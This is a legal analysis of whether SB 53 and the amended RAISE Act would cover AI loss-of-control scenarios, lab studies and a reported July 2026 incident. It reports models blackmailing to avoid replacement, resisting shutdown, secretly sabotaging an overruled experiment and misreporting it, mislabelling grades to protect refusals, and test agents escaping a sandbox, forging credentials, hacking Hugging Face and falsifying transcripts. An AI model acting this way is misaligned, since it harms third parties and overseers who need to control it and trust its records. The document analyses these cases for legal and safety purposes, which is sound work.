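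If the 60 passengers died instead, the captain's crime would probably be manslaughter, which is not on the list. New York's Attorney General could argue that the captain had also assaulted the passengers, because they had suffered physical injuries. A court might well agree, because it would be absurd for the clause to cover a model that wounds 60 people but not one that kills them.

New York's Penal Law puts most kinds of stealing under larceny, including embezzlement, false pretences and extortion. The section that defines larceny uses "theft" only in the names of two forms, wage theft and deed theft. The amended RAISE Act's phrase "theft by false pretense" comes from California. This mismatch raises the question of which state's definitions to use, though a court is unlikely to decide that stealing a billion dollars falls outside the clause because New York calls it grand larceny. The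 New York State Assembly's print of the original RAISE Act referred to crimes in "the penal law", but neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act names a code.

A court could give the four words their general meaning, as the US Supreme Court did with "burglary" in *Taylor v. United States* (1990). That would solve the problem with theft but bring back the others. In everyday speech, many people would call the threat at the dam extortion because it is a kind of blackmail, and a ferry accident is not an assault.

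The states also differ on what a thief must intend. Suppose a model at a brokerage puts $1.2 billion of clients' cash into a risky trade without permission, plans to return the money the next day, and loses it all. In California, an employee who did this would probably have committed embezzlement, a form of theft, since an intention to repay is no defence. Larceny in New York requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property or to appropriate it, which the courts take to mean doing so more or less permanently. In *People v Jennings* (1986), the state's highest court rejected larceny charges over an armoured-car company's brief investment of a client's cash because the company lacked that intention.

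### Serious crimes left off the list

Several crimes missing from the list could kill more than 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. Some are still covered indirectly by a listed crime. Robbery includes stealing, for example. In New York, a death caused in the course of arson, burglary, kidnapping or robbery can be murder even if nobody intended it, so the clause could apply to a model that started a fatal fire. The list also omits New York's offence of creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference. It is a felony even if nobody gets hurt, according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* (2014).

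Otherwise, the conduct has to count as a cyberattack or as evasion. California's definition of a cyberattack for schools requires a lack of authorisation. If courts use a similar test, a model that breaks into someone else's network will commit a cyberattack, but a model that does damage with passwords its owner gave it will not. The examples below assume that courts use this test and that the harm meets the thresholds.

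| Crime left off | Example | Cyberattack? | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | The heat-wave deaths, if the model never considered the danger | No, because it had authority over the supply | No, because nobody had told it to keep the power on |
| Arson | A model overcharges batteries in a depot and starts a $2 billion fire | Only if it entered the charging system without authorisation | Only if it got round a command or perhaps a safety limit |
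| Kidnapping | A model locks 400 passengers in a driverless train, and 60 suffer severe heatstroke | Only if it had no authority over the train | Yes, if it blocked the staff's commands to open the doors |
| Sabotage | A model hacks into a rival company's turbines and wrecks $1.5 billion of them | Yes | Not if its developer and user wanted the attack |
| Coercion | A model threatens the weather forecaster by email | No, unless it also broke into her computer | No, because she has no control over it |

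The manslaughter example is the most troubling, because the model kills 70 people while acting with permission and disobeying nobody. New York's offence of reckless assault would not cover this case, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The Rhode Island bill would have covered it if a person who did the same would have been negligent. The March 2025 version of SB 53 might also have covered it, because that version included crimes of gross negligence. The July 2025 version probably would not have, because the serious or violent felonies it covered include voluntary manslaughter but generally not involuntary manslaughter.

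## Research scenarios and laboratory experiments tested against the wording

Researchers have published many scenarios, and most would do far more damage than the two laws' definitions require. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for the AI evaluator Apollo Research and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They put the least costly at about $30 billion, and four of the 12 ended in human extinction.

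Stix and colleagues call an event only a "deviation" if it costs less than about $1.4 billion. They took this threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event once it caused $1 billion in economic losses, and they adjusted the figure for inflation. The legislatures chose almost the same number but count only damage to property or loss of it. Stix and colleagues also mention a real coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. If a frontier model did the same, the loss would probably be far below both thresholds, and since nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report.

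Published scenarios that fall outside the definition usually do so because the harm doesn't come from a single incident or because no model does one of the listed things, and seldom because the harm is too small.

### Sudden escape

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI. Active loss of control requires a model with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against its overseers, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The evasion clause fits active loss of control well.

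Suppose a cloud company uses a frontier model to maintain its data centres. One Friday the model copies itself to three other companies' servers, locks the engineers out and shuts down programs that compete with it for computing power, including some that hospitals depend on. Ninety patients die before the engineers cut the electricity on Monday. The model has evaded its user's control, more than 50 people have died, and a court would almost certainly treat the weekend's events as one incident. The developer would also have to report a loss-of-control incident.

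The developer's best argument would be that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not yet work alone for long enough to cause such a disaster, although the length of task they could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 2.7 times as long by December, so a developer assessing a new model now could not safely rely on the February judgement.

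A person might also direct a system to escape, out of malice or because they have become attached to it and want to free it from restrictions. Suppose a customer asks a model to copy its weights out of the developer's reach, and it does. The customer is in full control throughout, but the model itself leaves the developer's systems, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the user gets around the developer's rules. The evasion clause therefore probably applies if the case meets the rest of the definition.

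Stix and colleagues expect that loss of control could also begin with a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to a model's goals. If a fault made a model set 70 patients' drug pumps to a fatal dose, and the model stopped as soon as a nurse told it to, the deaths would fall outside the definition because the model would have done none of the things listed. It would not have evaded anyone's control, and a person who made the same mistake would not have committed murder.

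### Control that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions while the economy appears to thrive. People might stay rich through share ownership or government payments, but they could no longer direct resources towards the ends they chose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies this kind of dependence as accidental loss of control. It warns that people may lose the skills they need to survive without AI, or may be unable to agree to switch it off.

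Suppose a city's ambulance service hands its dispatching to a frontier model, one district at a time, over six years. Response times improve, the council approves every step, and the last human dispatchers retire. In the seventh year the model begins sending ambulances to the wrong addresses. It stops when the managers tell it to, but nobody remembers how to dispatch by hand, and 60 people die in one night.

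This disaster falls outside the definition, even though a single incident caused enough deaths and no one meaningfully supervised the model's work. The model obeyed the order to stop, so it did not evade control, and sending an ambulance to the wrong street by mistake is not murder. A lack of oversight is not enough by itself, however many people die. If the model had blocked the managers' order, the evasion clause would have applied.

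The developer might still have to report these deaths, even though the risk of them was never a catastrophic risk, because a loss-of-control incident does not require evasion. The developer could reply that the managers never lost control of the model, since they switched it off without difficulty. That seems right on these facts, but the argument would be harder to make if the managers had left the faulty model running because they had no other way to send ambulances.

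*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. By this definition, the city lost control either way when it could no longer get ambulances to patients. But the legislatures wrote "loss of control of a frontier model", which most naturally means losing control of the model, not of the city's affairs.

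The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) compares losing control of AI to going bankrupt in Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, "gradually, and then suddenly". The two laws deal mainly with sudden loss of control. During the six years of handover, the developer would have to assess the dispatch model only for the listed kinds of catastrophe, which do not include dependence.

Some researchers doubt the gradual scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A developer could argue from this that a decline over several decades is too speculative to be foreseeable, but it would rarely need to, because these scenarios usually fail the other conditions first.

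### Many models and many incidents

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accidental loss of control also includes cases where many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise, or compete until they exhaust a vital resource, such as energy or the cash in a financial market.

In a hypothetical case, five frontier models from five developers are buying electricity for factories during a cold January. They bid against one another thousands of times a second, driving up the price until the local utility runs out of credit. The power fails for two days and 65 people freeze to death. Every model does what its user wants and none commits a listed crime, so the definition does not cover the deaths.

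If one of the models had set off the price rise by breaking into a rival's bidding system and disabling it, its developer would clearly fall within the definition, because the incident would include an unsupervised cyberattack. The other four developers might too. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer's work with "a frontier model" must materially contribute to the harm, and the incident must involve "a frontier model" doing one of the listed things. Because the second phrase is "a frontier model" rather than "the frontier model", the two need not be the same model. On a literal reading, a developer's own model could behave perfectly and still create a catastrophic risk by making another company's rogue model more destructive. A court might hesitate to adopt that reading, because a developer can hardly test its competitors' models.

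When copies of one model fail, it may be unclear whether the harm comes from one incident or many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way. Suppose a developer releases a faulty update on Monday, and on Tuesday copies of its model in 80 factories each ignore a command to stop and seriously injure one worker. The shared cause and date are good grounds for counting the injuries as a single incident, though staff at each factory would describe a separate accident. If the same fault injured 80 workers over a year, there would probably be 80 incidents, each far below the threshold.

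The developer would still have to report each injury as a loss-of-control incident, so officials might receive 80 reports about a fault that the developer never had to include in a catastrophic risk assessment.

### Losing political control

A model could also take power without hurting anyone. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes one account of this, called "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

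Suppose a state legislature uses a frontier model to draft bills and brief its members. The model leaves out options it has learned to disfavour, ignores instructions to include them, and tells members that its briefings are complete. For ten years the members mostly pass the laws it prefers. The model has clearly evaded its users' control, but nobody has died and nothing has been damaged. Political authority is not property in any ordinary sense, so the harm condition excludes the case.

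The deception provision would not apply either, because the model lied to its users, not its developer. Even if it had also deceived the developer, that would not have increased any catastrophic risk. If Congress had adopted the model instead, the developer could also argue that following its advice was lawful federal activity.

Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy, because of its uncertain nature. Their method required an economic cost for every scenario. The legislatures required a number of victims or a value for the property, and the slow loss of a legislature's independence can't be measured in either way.

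### Blackmail in a simulated company

Laboratory experiments are closer to the conduct that the laws do list. The best known is Anthropic's 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported it for Fortune. In the study's central scenario, a model had access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers left the model little choice but to accept replacement or use the secret, and most of the leading models usually threatened to reveal the affair.

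In a more extreme version, an executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most models would let him die when he planned to replace them and their goals conflicted with his. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

*From 8B to Frontier* extended the study to 22 models in 2026 and shows that blackmail rates have diverged between developers since the original study. The table compares the rates for models given no special instructions.

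| Developer | Model in the 2025 study | Rate | Model in the 2026 extension | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

Small differences between the columns mean little, since GPT-4.1 scored 80% in the first study and 91% in the second. Instructions affected some models much more than others. Telling GPT-4.1 not to jeopardise human safety cut its rate from 91% to 9%, while the same instruction only reduced DeepSeek V3.2's from 94% to 73%. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed at 0% or 1% even when the researchers told them nobody would review their actions.

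A low rate of harmful behavior in one scenario did not guarantee a low rate in another. Qwen 2.5 7B never resorted to blackmail, but it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs and let the executive die in 11%. A model that small is far below the 10^26-operation threshold, so neither law would cover it.

If a frontier model threatened an engineer at its developer outside an experiment, the company probably wouldn't have to report it, because the threat would have injured nobody and deceived nobody. The company might have to report it if the model posed as a colleague to stop its replacement, as one small model did in the 2026 extension. That would be deceiving the developer to defeat a control, and the company would have to decide whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The impersonation would not count if the engineer worked for a customer. Letting an executive die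 would probably be reportable wherever it happened, as long as the death resulted from loss of control.

After such results, a developer with a high-scoring model would have difficulty calling its threats unforeseeable. But the risk is catastrophic only if someone is in a position where giving in to a threat, or losing the model's help, would endanger more than 50 people. A company that offers the model only for office email can reasonably argue that this risk is immaterial, but the argument is much weaker if the company also supplies the model to run a dam.

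### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive on shutdown resistance. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

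Instructions again made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% once they said that this instruction took priority over all others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance either by explaining how to comply or by giving a reason for the shutdown.

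Outside a test, an identical event would not be reportable, because the model would have ignored its developer's command openly and produced only a few extra maths answers. It may not be evasion if the model misunderstood which instruction took priority, which the DeepMind results suggest was part of the problem. A developer assessing risk would still have to take the event seriously. If an unclear command is enough to keep a model running, this will eventually happen somewhere it could cause harm, such as a chemical plant.

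Thorstad argues that the study provides little evidence of an existential risk. The task involved no significant harm, it was one study of one task, most models caused few problems once given clear instructions, and the DeepMind results weaken the findings further. These are good reasons not to expect human extinction, but they count for less under the two laws, which require a danger to only 51 people.

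Thorstad doubts that shutdown resistance is widespread partly because the problem is concentrated in one model, Grok 4. That point also applies differently in a legal setting, because each developer has to assess its own models. If xAI were supplying Grok 4 for work in which a failed shutdown could kill people, other developers' better results would not help it argue that the risk was immaterial.

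### Sabotage and false labels in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest laboratory match to a deception incident. Models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where managers had overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly arranged for the experiment to have no effect, then reported that it had finished successfully. The model admitted this only when a manager asked pointed questions.

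Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once. The ten other models never hid interference in their 200 combined runs, but many interfered and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered and told the team in 13 of 20 runs.

If this had happened during ordinary work at Google, it would have met several conditions for a deception incident. The model deceived its own developer, and nobody had designed the work to elicit deception. Google could argue that the model subverted an experiment, which is neither a control nor monitoring. That argument is fairly weak, because training is one of the main ways a developer controls what its models do, and a false progress report defeats the monitoring of that training. The main uncertainty is whether the event would show materially increased catastrophic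 risk. It probably would if the model had ruined the safety training of a more powerful model, but it might not if the model had ruined a study of chatbots' politeness.

The open interference would not be reportable at all, since the models told the team what they had done.

Another experiment tested models that grade other models' behaviour. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because the model under review had refused its operator's instructions, usually for understandable ethical reasons. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases when the researchers said the correct one would train future models out of such refusals. When they said it would have the opposite effect, the error rate fell to 17%. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 86% error rate to 7%, but in most cases the model then declined to give a valid label.

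Developers use such graders to train models and to flag suspicious actions, so a grader that knowingly gives wrong labels is subverting its developer's monitoring in a fairly literal sense. Declining to answer is different because it deceives nobody. One wrong label would hardly increase catastrophic risk, but the condition of increased risk would be much easier to meet if a developer found that its main monitoring system had been excusing dangerous conduct for months.

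In the study's simulation of financial fraud, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records to help a dishonest founder in 13 of 20 runs. This failure did not involve evading control, because the model was obeying its user. In another run, it warned the investors after the founder told it to stop. That would be evasion in the plain sense of the word, although it protected the victims of the fraud.

A large developer would most naturally address the risk of such sabotage in its assessment of internal use. The summary of that assessment is confidential, so the public might never see the details.

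### From a test score to a material risk

Constructed scenarios can prove that a model is capable of a type of behaviour under some conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will happen in practice. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the misbehaviour rates to rank developers. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model. Under their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in those runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of about 16%.

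A 96% blackmail score measures how often a model blackmails someone in the test scenario, not how likely it is to do so in an ordinary office. Suppose companies deploy a model in a million offices, and each year one office in 100,000 puts it in a position like the one in Anthropic's study. The model would face ten such situations a year, and at a 96% rate it would make nine or ten threats. A model that scored zero in 100 runs might make none, but its true rate could be almost 4%, which would mean a threat every two or three years.

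The experiment measures only how often a model fails the test. Nobody knows how often such situations arise in real offices, and a developer would also have to estimate how often a threat succeeds and how often success leads to more than 50 casualties. A tiny chance at any of these steps could make the overall risk immaterial, even for a model that fails the test every time.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test, and a reader suggested that this could explain its low score. Recognising a test could also make misbehaviour more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model, and hid its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues consider these numbers too small to show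 whether the suspicion affected the sabotage.

How a model was trained also affects what a low score shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on scenarios similar to the test lowered its measured misconduct without improving its behaviour in other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on ethical advice to users generalised better. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail.

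Anthropic says that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, but that its audits cannot rule out Claude choosing to take "catastrophic autonomous action". The first statement supports treating the risk as immaterial for now. The second does not show that the risk is material, since failing to rule out such action is not a reason to expect it, but it does give a developer a reason to keep testing and to reassess the risk with each new model.

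A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, even if it concludes that the risk is low. If it used a blackmail or shutdown test in an assessment, the result belongs in the summary, although nobody has to report the test as an incident. But the legislatures did not specify which tests a developer must run or how detailed the summary must be, so a sentence saying that the model passed its "control evaluations" might be enough.

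That sentence might still violate the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk if the developer had trained the model on near-copies of the test, knew that it behaved worse elsewhere, and reported the score of zero without explanation. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would be little help if the developer's own researchers had warned that the score meant little.

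## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident tested against the wording

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did much of what the control clauses describe. But nobody was hurt, and a California official said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. He did not mention the deception provision, which does not require harm and may well have applied.

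### How the models reached Hugging Face

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran each copy of a model (an "agent") in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI also ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have.

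Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that an internal server that supplied software packages let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. METR's small team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of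 the transcripts, so it warned that its report probably contains errors.

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages on the package server and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this late in the month |
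| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package server | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the takeover on 5 July, replaced the server and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' login credentials | Did not detect this |
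| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect this |
| 19–21 July | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | Received an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, TIME, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

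The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. An OpenAI representative told California legislators that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. OpenAI stopped training and running the experimental model on 25 July, and as of 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

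OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions to the tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they expected OpenAI's scoring software to check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier. TIME reported in July that the agents obtained information that helped them score higher, but OpenAI later said the attack had not improved their scores.

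Accounts also differ on what the agents understood. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. In the transcripts that METR read, however, agents repeatedly noted that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, though a few refused and called it unethical.

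### Whether the models were frontier models

The duties apply only if the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI described the experimental model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not establish whether it passed that threshold. "Scale" may refer to the number of weights, and two models of the same size can take very different amounts of computation to train.

It makes no difference that the experimental model was a prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used, since both laws cover unreleased models.

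Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company had met the act's thresholds when the legislature passed it. The act passed ten months before the incident, and AI companies have trained many models since. If only GPT-5.6 Sol was above the threshold, the analysis would have to rest on the 5% of agents that were copies of it. Their actions would still matter, because one ran code on a Hugging Face server and others copied private data.

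### An unsupervised cyberattack

Assuming the models were frontier models, the break-in was plainly a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. California's law for schools has a narrower definition, which requires altering or damaging systems or data, or locking out legitimate users. The break-in probably meets that definition too, because the agents modified a private code repository and started new programs on Hugging Face's computers. The credentials they used were already exposed on the internet, but that did not make the access lawful.

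Neither law requires the victim to be outside the company, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package server may also have been a cyberattack. The takeover disabled the server on 4 July.

For a cyberattack, a court would not have to decide what the agents intended. Intent would have been hard to settle here. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote that authorisation had arrived. If a human employee had done the same, a jury would have had to consider whether he honestly believed he had permission. A prosecutor would have replied that the "GO" came from a colleague with no authority to give it.

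The harder question is whether the attack had "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that "no human directed the intrusions". His statement is true but does not quite answer the question, because people can supervise something they did not direct.

OpenAI's best argument is that its staff were involved throughout the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They designed the test and approved its restart. They also investigated the agents' activity on 27 June and decided to let it continue, then shut down the package server on 5 July. But nobody at OpenAI was watching the agents when they carried out the attack. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. By its own estimate, the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more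 than a day before the breach.

The autonomous-crime clause applies less clearly to the agents' activity in June, because a person looked at some of it. If the investigation on 27 June was meaningful oversight, the clause may not cover what the agents did while staff allowed the test to run. The wording permits this argument, though it would be strange for a rule to treat a company's tolerance of an attack as supervision.

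Hugging Face's staff also intervened, by locking the agents out. The clause does not specify whose intervention counts. If a victim's intervention counted, a cyberattack might fall outside the clause whenever its target stopped it, which the legislatures can hardly have wanted. In any case, the agents had already been inside for two days when the staff locked them out.

### Evading OpenAI's control

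OpenAI was both the developer and the user in these tests, so the only control the agents could have evaded was OpenAI's. It had meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another, and they got around both restrictions. If "control" includes technical safeguards, the agents evaded it.

The agents probably also evaded control on the narrower reading, under which control means the power to direct a model and stop it. METR says the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The agents discussed this limit at length and worked hard to get around it. When OpenAI replaced the package server and blocked one of their routes, agents in the next round of tests found another within about a day.

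The main point in OpenAI's favour is that it could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. It ended the tests soon after the alert on 19 July, and neither report describes an agent resisting shutdown. At the hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, declined to classify the event. He said loss of control has both technical and legal meanings, and that relevant factors include whether a model was pursuing its given objective and whether humans could contain it.

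OpenAI has a reasonable case on the first of these factors, because the agents were still trying to pass the test. But a model can evade control while pursuing an assigned goal, and the evasion clause does not mention goals. As for containment, the power to stop the agents was of little use to OpenAI while it did not know they had escaped. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to find out that its models might be responsible.

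In its post of 26 August, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", without saying that it was itself a loss-of-control incident.

### No injuries, and the state's position

None of the published accounts mentions any death or injury. Without one, the event does not qualify as a loss-of-control incident, no matter how much control OpenAI lost, and it does not fall under the provision on model weights. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported that the agents had copied any weights, either. The models "escaped" only in the sense that they could act on other companies' computers while still running on OpenAI's.

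The damage must also have been far below $1 billion. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt several of its systems. OpenAI said its research delays were also costly, but lost time is not damage to property. On the stricter reading of harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", there was therefore nothing to report.

The broader reading would require only some harm, if the danger behind it was large enough. Hugging Face's repairs would then count if OpenAI could have foreseen a material risk of its agents contributing to a billion-dollar attack. That is easier to argue after July than before, though OpenAI already knew on 5 July that its agents had taken over a server to get round a test's limits.

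At the hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through Cal OES's portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not say which threshold. Bauer-Kahan listed the possibilities as computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion, and asked whether the law gave the state enough information. Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

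A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That does not explain why this incident, in which the company's own models were the attackers, did not qualify.

Neither official mentioned deception, the one kind of incident for which the amount of harm does not matter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also omitted it, listing only the other three kinds in its summary of the act. TIME reported that companies must disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan also told the hearing that loss of control had to reach those figures, but a single injury is enough.

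Snow also had less information than the public has now. Sixteen days after he spoke, METR published its evidence that the agents had falsified their records. Mission Local's article appeared after METR's report, but the spokesperson's statement in it still did not address that evidence.

### The case for a deception incident

The agents expected OpenAI's scoring software to read the transcripts of their actions, so many looked for ways to alter the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in this, and some developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear evidence of such false entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

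A false record of this kind is deceptive on any definition. OpenAI could object that the agents were not deceiving "the frontier developer", since METR found that they reasoned only about fooling the scoring software, not people. This objection is weak, because an employee who enters false hours into a payroll program deceives his employer even if no human reads the entry. Similarly, the transcripts were OpenAI's records, and the agents thought the software would judge them on OpenAI's behalf.

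It is more doubtful whether the agents were trying to subvert "controls or monitoring". A scorer normally measures how well a model performs, and cheating to raise a score isn't the same as subverting monitoring. But these agents were trying to defeat a check on whether they had followed the rules, and such a check is a form of monitoring. It should not matter that the check was imaginary, because a failed attempt also counts.

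The argument can also be made without relying on the scorer. In June and again in July, agents used forged credentials to pose as administrators of OpenAI's package server. The server's access restrictions were controls, and a forged credential is a false claim about the user's identity. OpenAI would answer that this makes almost any hacking of a developer's systems "deceptive", and that the legislatures would have written "unauthorised access" if they had meant it, as they did for model weights. A court could accept either argument, though forging an administrator's identity is closer to deception than entering a system left unsecured.

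#### Whether the deception showed increased catastrophic risk

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's reaction is the best evidence that it did. The company said the incident showed that capable agents can now bypass technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It locked away the experimental model, paused some of its most important training and changed its monitoring rules. After this response, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

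The counterargument is that the hacking, rather than the false entries, alarmed OpenAI. METR saw only small and obvious tests of the method, such as a transcript that showed "SPOOFTEST" where it should have shown "REAL". No agent in METR's sample used the method to hide a serious act. OpenAI could add that the experimental model was never going to reach customers, and that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of its public product.

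That defence is stronger for the false transcripts than for the forged credentials, which gave the agents control of a server that other research depended on. It also takes a narrow view of the transcripts, because investigators rely on such records to find out what a model has done. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated falsification. An agent able to hide a harmless command could hide a harmful one the same way. If agents with this ability broke into a software company whose updates reach thousands of hospitals, its engineers would have to rely on records that the agents could have altered.

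#### Whether the test was designed to elicit it

The evaluation exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception of the developer. OpenAI could reply that the test requires breaking through security controls. But the task is to break into a target program that the testers supply, and the instructions ruled out other methods.

The impossible tasks did encourage cheating. METR quotes an estimate from the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. But these tasks were included by accident, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable, so the test was not "designed" to provoke deception. The agents sent messages and accessed the internet in May during training runs, which were not evaluations, but it is less clear that this involved deceiving OpenAI.

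The event was probably a deception incident if the models were frontier models. OpenAI has a strong argument only on the condition about increased risk, and its public statements weaken that argument.

The deadline is harder to determine. If the 15-day period began when OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. But OpenAI may have learned of the false transcripts only later, from its own investigation or METR's. If it first learned of them from METR's published report, the deadline was 10 September, but this is unlikely because METR had shared earlier drafts. METR's report does not show who at OpenAI knew what, or when, because the two organizations had agreed to exclude OpenAI's own investigation from METR's work.

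### The same facts under original RAISE

After OpenAI's announcement, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 "would have required disclosure", according to TIME. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for the change to the bill. Wiener similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident in several ways.

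Bores is right about most of the wording. Two of the four kinds of safety incident in the New York State Assembly's print of the original RAISE Act fit easily, because the agents autonomously did things no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls suffered a critical failure. The other two fit badly, because the weights did not escape and calling the agents' work for one another "unauthorized use" of a model would be a stretch.

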